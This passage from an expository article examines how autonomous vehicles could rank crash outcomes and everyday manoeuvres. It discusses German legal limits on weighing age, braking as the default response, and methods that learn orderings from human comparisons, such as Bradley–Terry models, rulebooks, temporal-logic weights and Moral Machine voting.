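- takes account of the importance of different legal interests when harm to one or another is unavoidable, with human life as the highest priority
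- does not give further weight to personal characteristics when danger to one human life or another is unavoidable.

The age-based ranking would breach both the commission's rule and the law. Evans and colleagues acknowledge the conflict with the commission's rule and suggest that ranking road users by type, according to how vulnerable they are, might comply with it. All pedestrians would then rank above all vehicle passengers, and a 40-year-old pedestrian would have the same protection as a child pedestrian.

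However, a ranking that ignores personal characteristics can still treat some people badly. In their scene, the people in the Citroën outranked those in the BMW only because the Citroën had an old person in it. Without age, the two groups rank equally, so threshold egoism no longer protects the people in the Citroën. At 15 m/s, the BMW would swerve into them because that is less harmful to its passengers than hitting the wall.

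### Tracking what society will accept

Evans and colleagues reply that valences are meant to reflect what a society will accept, not what a person is worth. They argue that an ethics policy cannot ignore public opinion, because society will lose the benefits of autonomous vehicles if people refuse to use them. They also warn against relying on public opinion alone. Keeping claims separate from valences is supposed to prevent this, because physical harm still counts whatever the public prefers.

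The separation does not always provide that protection. When the pedestrian was changed from a child to an adult, the harm scores stayed the same and the valence alone changed the outcome. Public acceptance is also a weak justification to give the person who loses. The theory draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, under which principles must be ones that nobody could reasonably reject, and the 40-year-old has good grounds to reject this one. Evans and colleagues concede that the principle a designer chooses may not meet Scanlon's test.

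Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, clarify that a valence should reflect considerations that physical harm alone might miss, such as vulnerability, fairness or liability, rather than popularity. This only partly answers the objection, because they still list age groups and genders as possible criteria, and one of their examples always puts child pedestrians ahead of passengers.

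Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair propose a stricter role for public opinion in their 2025 book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. According to Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, they consider a policy better supported the more closely it fits both public preferences and established moral theories, and they use human rights to settle unclear cases. Surveys conflict on whether age should count, as do moral theories, so they reject it as a criterion on the basis of the right to equality. Hölzer finds the proposal compelling but notes that human rights may rule out some policies without identifying a single correct one.

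Evans and colleagues assume that a car's software can detect age and gender, but Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, writes that current systems cannot do so reliably and cannot always count the people involved. Banning cars from weighing age does not guarantee equal treatment, because children are smaller and therefore harder for sensors to detect. To reduce that disadvantage, developers may have to label children in their training data, which would use age to improve detection without ranking lives by it.

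### What an ordering may still use

**Severity of harm** is the safest basis for an ordering, because German law requires the system to reduce harm. But age and physical constitution affect how badly a crash injures someone. An older pedestrian is more likely to die, so a precise estimate of harm could bring age back into the decision. Geisslinger and colleagues avoided this by leaving age and gender out of their harm formula. The law does not list the characteristics it covers or specify whether they may affect a prediction of injury.

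Evans and colleagues discuss an example from the transport researcher Noah Goodall in which a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Hitting the rider with the helmet would probably cause less harm, but it would penalise that rider for taking a precaution and could discourage others from wearing helmets.

Even with agreed harm scores, designers must decide how to combine them. These are the results of applying three simple rules, none of which uses valences, to the published scores for the BMW.

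| Rule | 15 m/s | 7.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest total, counting each vehicle once | Wall | Wall |
| Lowest total, counting each person | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |
| Smallest harm to whoever is worst off | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |

*Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (de Moura, Chatila and colleagues, 2020), a companion paper, tested three ways of combining harm without valences. In the simulation, two pedestrians step into the road, the car moves into the opposite lane, and the researchers suddenly place an oncoming vehicle in its path. Every version of the car hit a pedestrian. The impact speed was 3.1 m/s for the utilitarian version, which minimised total harm, and 4 m/s for the contractarian version, which started from the most equal distribution of harm.

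The egalitarian version weighted harm by how unequally it was distributed, and it made the car accelerate and hit a pedestrian at 4.5 m/s. Holding the car's speed with the same steering would have lowered the expected harm to every road user, but the formula ranked accelerating higher because it spread the harm across both pedestrians. An ordering can therefore comply with a ban on using personal characteristics and still favour an option that is worse for everyone. The method was also far too slow for a moving car. Planning one extra step ahead increased the calculation time from 60 to 802 seconds.

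**The number of people** matters in the BMW scene. Counting each vehicle once favours the wall, but counting the three people in the BMW separately favours hitting the pedestrian. The law does not mention numbers. A duty to reduce harm seems to support saving more people, but the commission's ban on offsetting victims counts against this. Its members did not fully agree on whether a car should minimise deaths when several people are already in immediate danger. Paulo and Kirchmair support saving the larger group, partly because they report that 81.6% of people in a survey preferred this even when they could choose equal treatment. Hölzer argues that they reversed the figures and that 81.6% chose equal treatment.

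**Responsibility for the danger** has some support in the commission's protection of uninvolved people. Evans and colleagues adopted a similar restriction in 2023, along with a requirement to follow traffic law even in a dilemma. For example, a car could never mount the pavement, where pedestrians may have played no part in the danger. In the BMW scene, this principle would protect the people in the Citroën.

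It is less clear how to choose between the pedestrian and the BMW's passengers. The pedestrian may have caused the danger by stepping out, but the passengers chose to travel in a vehicle that can kill people. Most people would also hold a small child less responsible than an adult, but the car would have to use the pedestrian's age to make that allowance. The law does not mention responsibility.

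### Braking as the default

Hölzer would avoid most of these comparisons by making braking the default response to an impending crash. This resembles an existing United Nations regulation for automated lane-keeping systems, R157, which allows a car to swerve only if the manoeuvre:

- is at least as safe as braking for both the occupants and other road users
- does not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path
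- does not force a vehicle in the target lane to brake unmanageably hard.

Under these conditions, the BMW could not swerve into the Citroën. It could not swerve into the wall either if swerving must be at least as safe for the passengers considered separately, because hitting the wall would harm them more than staying in lane. The BMW would therefore brake and hit the child at either speed, and it would do the same with a pedestrian of any age, whichever profile the designer preferred.

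Hölzer's main reason for recommending braking is that it is more predictable than swerving. A car that leaves its lane may lose grip, roll over or hit someone it has not detected. This argument is good when the car cannot reliably estimate the consequences of swerving, but weaker when it can, as in the simulated scene at 7.5 m/s, where hitting the wall would spare the child without putting the passengers at severe risk. Hölzer accepts this limit and recommends braking only until cars can manage the uncertainty of swerving.

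## Learning and checking orderings from people's comparisons

A rule that makes braking the default response to an impending crash does not rank most everyday manoeuvres, and engineers have mostly ranked those by their own judgement. Researchers can use other people's pairwise preferences to test such a ranking, set its weights or replace it. GenEth used pairs on which ethicists already agreed. Later researchers have asked drivers, students and website visitors, who often disagree.

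### Sixty-five drivers and one rulebook

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, tested a rulebook written at the self-driving car company Motional. They showed people pairs of videos in which a simulated car drove through the same scene in two ways, and asked which driving was more reasonable. The 65 annotators came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America and passed a test of easy pairs. They made 40,560 judgements, about 24 for each of 1,682 pairs. The pairs were drawn from 576 trajectories through 92 scenes.

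Experts wrote the rulebook's 14 rules and their priorities without seeing these data. Avoiding pedestrians and other vulnerable road users comes first, then avoiding vehicles, then staying on the road. Driving on the correct side ranks above keeping clear of vehicles to the left and right, and lane keeping is near the bottom. The rulebook leaves some rules unranked against each other, including left and right clearance, and it could not rank 118 of the pairs in the data.

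Helou and colleagues needed one correct answer per pair, so they fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the judgements. The model gives each trajectory a score *s* and assumes that:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B)).

How often people choose A depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, people choose A half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, they choose it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. Fitting the model finds the scores that make the observed choices most likely, and the trajectory with the higher score counts as the correct answer. Since the scores are all on a single scale, the correct answers can't form a cycle, even if the annotators' majorities did.

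The rulebook gave the correct answer for 78.9% of the pairs it could rank. The annotators' median agreement with the correct answers was 84.1%. Helou and colleagues added a small decision tree to handle the incomparable pairs, and the combination was correct for 78.4% of all pairs. Logistic regression, a weighted sum fitted to the data, reached 79.1%, and a random forest, in which many decision trees vote, reached 82.3%.

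These averages combine pairs that split the annotators with pairs that hardly anyone found difficult.

| Share of annotators choosing the more popular trajectory | Pairs | Rulebook with decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60% | 180 | 57.4% | 60.9% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 66.2% | 65.2% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 75.4% | 82.7% |
| Over 90% | 763 | 86.8% | 93.3% |

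Errors in the first row are weak evidence against the rulebook, because the drivers were almost evenly divided on those pairs. The last row is more informative because nearly every driver agreed on each pair, yet the rulebook and tree got about 13% of them wrong, or roughly 100 pairs.

### What the disagreements revealed

In one pair of trajectories, the car either passes much too close to a vehicle on its right or strays slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranks the close pass as better because driving on the correct side has priority, but all 14 annotators chose the other trajectory. This is the familiar weakness of lexicographic orders, in which even a slight violation of a higher rule outweighs a serious violation of a lower one. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher rule that fall below a threshold learned from data.

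Other disagreements concerned the rulebook's thresholds and scores rather than its priorities. All 14 annotators rejected a lane change that the car made only to keep the required distance from pedestrians who were off the road, which suggests that the required distance was too large. In another pair, 33 of 34 preferred a slow trajectory close to a pedestrian in the road to a much faster one, although the slow one had the worse violation score, because the score gave too little weight to speed. Because the rulebook keeps priorities, thresholds and scores separate, its designers could see which to change.

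In one pair, 34 annotators had to choose between hitting a vehicle and hitting a pedestrian. Twenty-nine chose hitting the vehicle, which the rulebook also ranks higher. The logistic regression and the random forest both ranked hitting the pedestrian higher. Helou and colleagues call the rulebook arguably better than the forest in this respect, despite its lower accuracy, because it always ranks a collision below any lesser violation.

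That standard is sensible, but it means the crowd was not really testing the top of the hierarchy. When drivers found the rulebook too cautious near pedestrians, the team took this as evidence against the rulebook, but when a model fitted to drivers' choices put a pedestrian at risk, the team took that as evidence against the model. The videos also did not always show clearly whether a collision had happened.

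The scenes had fine weather and no bicycles, traffic lights or stop signs, and the other road users never reacted to the car. Extending the rulebook by hand would be laborious, because someone must decide the priority between each pair of rules. Fourteen rules make 91 pairs, and the roughly 200 rules that nuTonomy expected to need would make 19,900.

### Learning preferences without rewarding violations

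In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) fit an ordering of trajectories to a person's choices while ranking every trajectory that breaks the rules below every one that follows them. For example, a passenger may like a rolling stop at a stop sign, which is illegal. The method can learn how the passenger likes the car to stop, but it always ranks a full stop above a rolling one.

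They write the rule in signal temporal logic, which applies temporal logic to measured quantities such as speed and position. Each trajectory receives a robustness value, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it. Higher values are better, unlike with a violation score. The value of "A and B" is the lower of the values for A and B, and the value of "A or B" is the higher of the two. The value of "always A" is the lowest value of A at any moment. The weighted version multiplies each value by a positive weight before taking the lowest or highest.

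Suppose the rule requires a car to stay at least 2 metres from a pedestrian and drive no faster than 8 m/s. The figures are invented.

| Trajectory | Distance margin | Speed margin | Unweighted value | Value with weights 0.5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 5 m away at 7 m/s | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: 3.5 m away at 4 m/s | 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| C: 1.5 m away at 3 m/s | −0.5 | 5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

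Without weights, B ranks highest. If the passenger prefers A, weights of 0.5 for distance and 1 for speed put A first. Trajectory C comes last with any positive weights, because a positive weight can't make C's negative margin positive.

The program searches for weights that rank the preferred trajectory first in as many of the person's pairs as possible. It only has to search between 0 and 1, because scaling larger weights down to that range doesn't change the ranking. If the person prefers a violating trajectory to a compliant one, no weights can reproduce that choice.

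When a rule requires a complete stop, the car's speed must be exactly zero. This leaves no margin, so the formula's value can never rise above zero and all lawful stops tie. Karagulle and colleagues replace the zero-speed condition with a signal that equals plus infinity when the car meets the condition and minus infinity when it does not. The rest of the formula then ranks the lawful stops.

### Two driving scenes

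The team tested the method on a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing, with eight participants for each. Participants compared 50 pairs of lawful trajectories per scene. The program learned from 35 pairs and predicted the preferences for the other 15, and the researchers repeated this with ten random splits. They compared the method with a Bradley–Terry model, which here computed scores from features of each trajectory, and with a support vector machine, a standard classifier.

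For one participant, they also tested whether each method would choose a lawful trajectory over one that broke the stop-sign rule.

| Method | Choices predicted, stop sign | Choices predicted, crossing | Lawful trajectory chosen, trained on lawful pairs | Lawful trajectory chosen, violations added to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted logic, random search | 77.0% | 91.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Bradley–Terry | 75.7% | 88.4% | 40% | 87% |
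| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% | 31% | 100% |

The guarantee did not reduce predictive accuracy here. The 100% figures follow from the mathematics and would hold for any participant. The 40% and 31% figures are more informative because both are worse than guessing. A model trained only on lawful driving may learn that its user prefers brisk approaches and then extend this preference to a car that never stops.

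Karagulle and colleagues found the best weights by trying 1,000 random sets. A second approach, improving the weights step by step, was much slower, and some adjustments that help it converge may weaken the guarantee. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) later turned the search into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, and tried it on robot navigation and Formula 1 data.

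The guarantee does not help when every trajectory breaks the rule. With the weights above, passing half a metre from the pedestrian at a legal speed scores −0.75, and exceeding the limit by 1 m/s with plenty of room scores −1. The car would choose to pass close to the pedestrian because it learned the weights from the passenger's preferences about lawful driving. A separate ordering should handle violations, since a passenger's comfort does not show which violation is worse.

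### A majority cycle with three voters

A passenger's weights can reasonably determine how smoothly the car stops, but choices that put other people at risk require a way to combine the views of people who disagree. Suppose three voters rank three manoeuvres: braking and hitting an obstacle, steering onto the verge, and crossing into the oncoming lane.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
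| 1 | Brake | Verge | Cross the line |
| 2 | Verge | Cross the line | Brake |
| 3 | Cross the line | Brake | Verge |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer braking to steering onto the verge. Voters 1 and 2 prefer steering onto the verge to crossing the line. Voters 2 and 3 prefer crossing the line to braking. These majorities form a cycle.

Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, compare majority preference with position dominance. One option position-dominates another if at least as many voters rank it first, at least as many rank it in the top two, and so on down the list. This relation is transitive, but it can leave options incomparable. In the example, each manoeuvre has one first place, one second and one third, so all three tie. The Schwartz rule, which ignores defeats within a cycle, also returns all three. Both methods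 avoid returning a cycle, but the car still has to pick one of the three manoeuvres.

Position dominance can also depend on which options the planner finds. If only voters 1 and 2 take part, the verge dominates braking, because both voters rank the verge in the top two. If the planner fails to generate the manoeuvre across the line, one of the same two voters prefers braking and the other prefers the verge, so the two manoeuvres tie.

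### Averaging 1.3 million voters

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, avoid cycles by fitting a model before any vote takes place. They used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 visitors to Moral Machine, a website about unavoidable crashes. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask people to compare pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a set of weights for each person. An outcome's utility to that person is the weighted sum of its features plus random noise.
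3. Average everyone's weights into a single set.
4. In an emergency, choose the available outcome with the highest average utility.

The second step uses the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which resembles Bradley–Terry but assumes normally distributed noise. The averaged model is a weighted sum, so it cannot produce a cycle.

Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that, under this model, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. One option swap-dominates another if every ranking that puts it above the other is at least as common as the same ranking with the two exchanged. In this model, an option with higher average utility swap-dominates every option with lower average utility. Therefore, if a rule treats all voters and options alike, and moving up someone's ranking never hurts an option, the rule will include the option with the highest average utility among its winners. Fioravanti and colleagues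 obtain similar results for majority preference and position dominance, provided that these relations are total preorders.

That condition excludes the cycle. In the three-voter example, no manoeuvre swap-dominates another, so the theorem does not apply to the votes themselves. Averaging utilities can still produce an answer. If each voter gives 2 points to a first choice, 1 to a second and 0 to a third, all three manoeuvres tie with an average of 1. If voter 2 feels strongly enough to give the verge 4 points, it averages 1.67 and wins, although two of the three voters prefer braking to the verge.

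It may be reasonable to give people with stronger feelings more influence, but the model infers strength of feeling from how consistently someone answers. It assumes the same amount of noise for everyone, so a person whose choices follow a clear pattern gets larger weights and more influence over the average. The model also fits 23 weights per visitor from only about 14 comparisons each. In a simulation with only ten weights per voter, Noothigattu and colleagues needed 30 comparisons per voter to reach 84.3% accuracy and 100 to reach 92.4%.

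On the Moral Machine data, the average model chose the same winner as a much slower vote among the individual models in 98.2% of tests with two options and 95.1% with ten. The vote used the Borda count, which awards each option points by its position in a ranking. Averaging therefore loses little information compared with the vote, but the researchers say they had no way to check whether either method matches what the visitors would have chosen together.

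The model's features include age, sex, fitness and profession, so using it on German roads would conflict with the ban on weighing personal characteristics. Noothigattu and colleagues intend the model only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and no law determines the choice.

### A neural network trained by two raters

*The Ethical Decision Head* uses no explicit weights. When braking cannot prevent a crash, a neural network takes over and chooses whether to keep the car's course, swerve left or swerve right. People compared pairs of simulated trajectories and picked the more ethical one in each pair. A second network learned from these choices to score actions so that the Bradley–Terry formula predicted which trajectory people would pick. The first network then learned by trial and error to earn a high reward, which was 70% learned score and 30% fixed safety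 terms.

The researchers wrote 200 crash scenes, each described by 40 numbers such as the car's speed and the pedestrians on each path, and kept 40 of the scenes for testing. For the utilitarian version, a written codebook defined the correct action as the one with the fewest pedestrian casualties. The correct action was swerving left in 100 scenes, keeping course in 60 and swerving right in 40.

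After training with human preferences, the network chose the correct action in 42.5% of the test scenes. A car that always swerved left would be right in half of the 200. Without human preferences, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. (This can't be a share of 40 scenes, so the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.)

According to the paper, the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and disliked actively redirecting harm, and the network faithfully learned these preferences. There are good reasons to doubt this explanation, although people do often judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful inaction. Only two people supplied the preferences. A dislike of intervening should also have discouraged swerving in either direction, but the network did swerve right and never swerved left. One figure caption attributes the divergence to overfitting to noise in the preferences, which contradicts the paper's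 claim that the model did not fail.

A written ordering would have made the cause easier to find. Helou and colleagues could trace a bad comparison to one threshold and propose a new value. A network has no written rule against swerving left for engineers to look up, so they have to infer the fault from its choices and retrain it, which may change its behaviour elsewhere.

Equal Bradley–Terry scores, like GenEth's ties, can hide a conflict. Raters who split evenly between braking and swerving produce the same scores as raters who do not care which the car chooses.

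### Weights for harm, legality and fairness

In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) keep the weights readable. They asked 89 people at a Dutch university, mostly students, to choose one of two possible actions by an automated vehicle, or neither, and excluded two who failed attention checks. Each of the 24 questions described the options by physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility, how much of a full life the victim had lived, legality and environmental harm.

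Their model has two stages. If one option involves at most a minor injury and the other a serious injury or death, the model chooses the first. Otherwise, it adds up the fitted weights for all six attributes of each option. The weights come from a multinomial logit model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options by dividing each option's e^(utility) by the sum over all options.

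The model predicted 63.8% of choices. Participants strongly disfavoured taking neither action, so guessing between the two actions would have been right nearly half the time. The weights are more interesting than the accuracy because they show which trade-offs the car would make.

| Change for the worse | Loss of utility, severe scenes | Loss of utility, minor scenes |
|---|---|---|
| More physical harm | 1.15 (serious injury to death) | 1.12 (no harm to minor injury) |
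| Any illegal action | At least 1.24 | At least 0.58 |
| Severe legal violation | 1.87 | 0.99 |

In minor scenes, the car would commit a severe violation to prevent a minor injury, but in severe scenes, all else being equal, it would not commit even a minor violation to reduce a death to a serious injury. Few people would accept both. In severe scenes, the difference is small enough to be an estimation error for a minor violation, but it is much larger for a severe violation. The first stage does not help, because it puts serious injury and death in the same group.

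Gros and colleagues asked about severe and minor harm in separate questions because they expected participants to avoid severe harm whatever else was at stake. This let them measure the other attributes, but it left two sets of weights that nobody had checked against each other. Anyone who reads the tables can still find the inconsistency between the two sets before a car acts on them. The researchers also want stakeholders to keep revising the weights, which would give people a chance to correct the inconsistency.

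### An ordinary road as a test

The Moral Machine and the Ethical Decision Head use scenes in which somebody will be hurt whatever the car does. These scenes reveal how an ordering ranks lives, but most drivers never face one. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) studied an everyday case in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. They asked 18 experts, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, about a car behind a slow cyclist. A double yellow line forbids overtaking, but the opposite lane is empty and the passenger is due at a meeting.

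The main question was what the car would do, but some experts also said what it should do. Only one, who was also the only expert with a legal background, said it should stay behind the cyclist. Several said it should overtake, because staying behind could frustrate other drivers, make the cyclist uneasy and even create danger. Experts cited safety for both choices, since some thought following was more cautious and others thought it disrupted traffic.

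Suryana and colleagues conclude that fixed hierarchies of reasons are hard to justify because the experts' priorities shifted with the situation, though their own guidelines always put safety first. The interviews are stronger evidence against always ranking law above comfort and efficiency than against always putting safety first. They also show that a ranking depends heavily on what "safety" means, and a planner would have to turn safety into a risk estimate before it could rank manoeuvres.

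A model can do well on crash scenes without representing delay, because delay matters little in a crash, but it does matter when choosing whether to overtake the cyclist. The rulebook in *The Reasonable Crowd* has no rule about making progress, so a car that stayed behind the cyclist at a proper distance could comply with all 14 rules indefinitely. Gros and colleagues had considered delay as an attribute but chose others that earlier participants had rated more relevant. If Karagulle and colleagues' formula included the ban on crossing the line, no set of weights could rank overtaking above following.

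Crash scenes are still necessary, because a model that handles the cyclist well might rank hitting a pedestrian above hitting a car, as the random forest did. A useful test would include both kinds of scene and score them separately, so that good results on thousands of ordinary overtakes could not hide a few fatal choices. Suryana and colleagues have collected some data for the ordinary scenes by asking the same experts to rank three manoeuvres (staying behind the cyclist, squeezing past in the same lane and overtaking in the opposite lane), but have left the analysis for later work.
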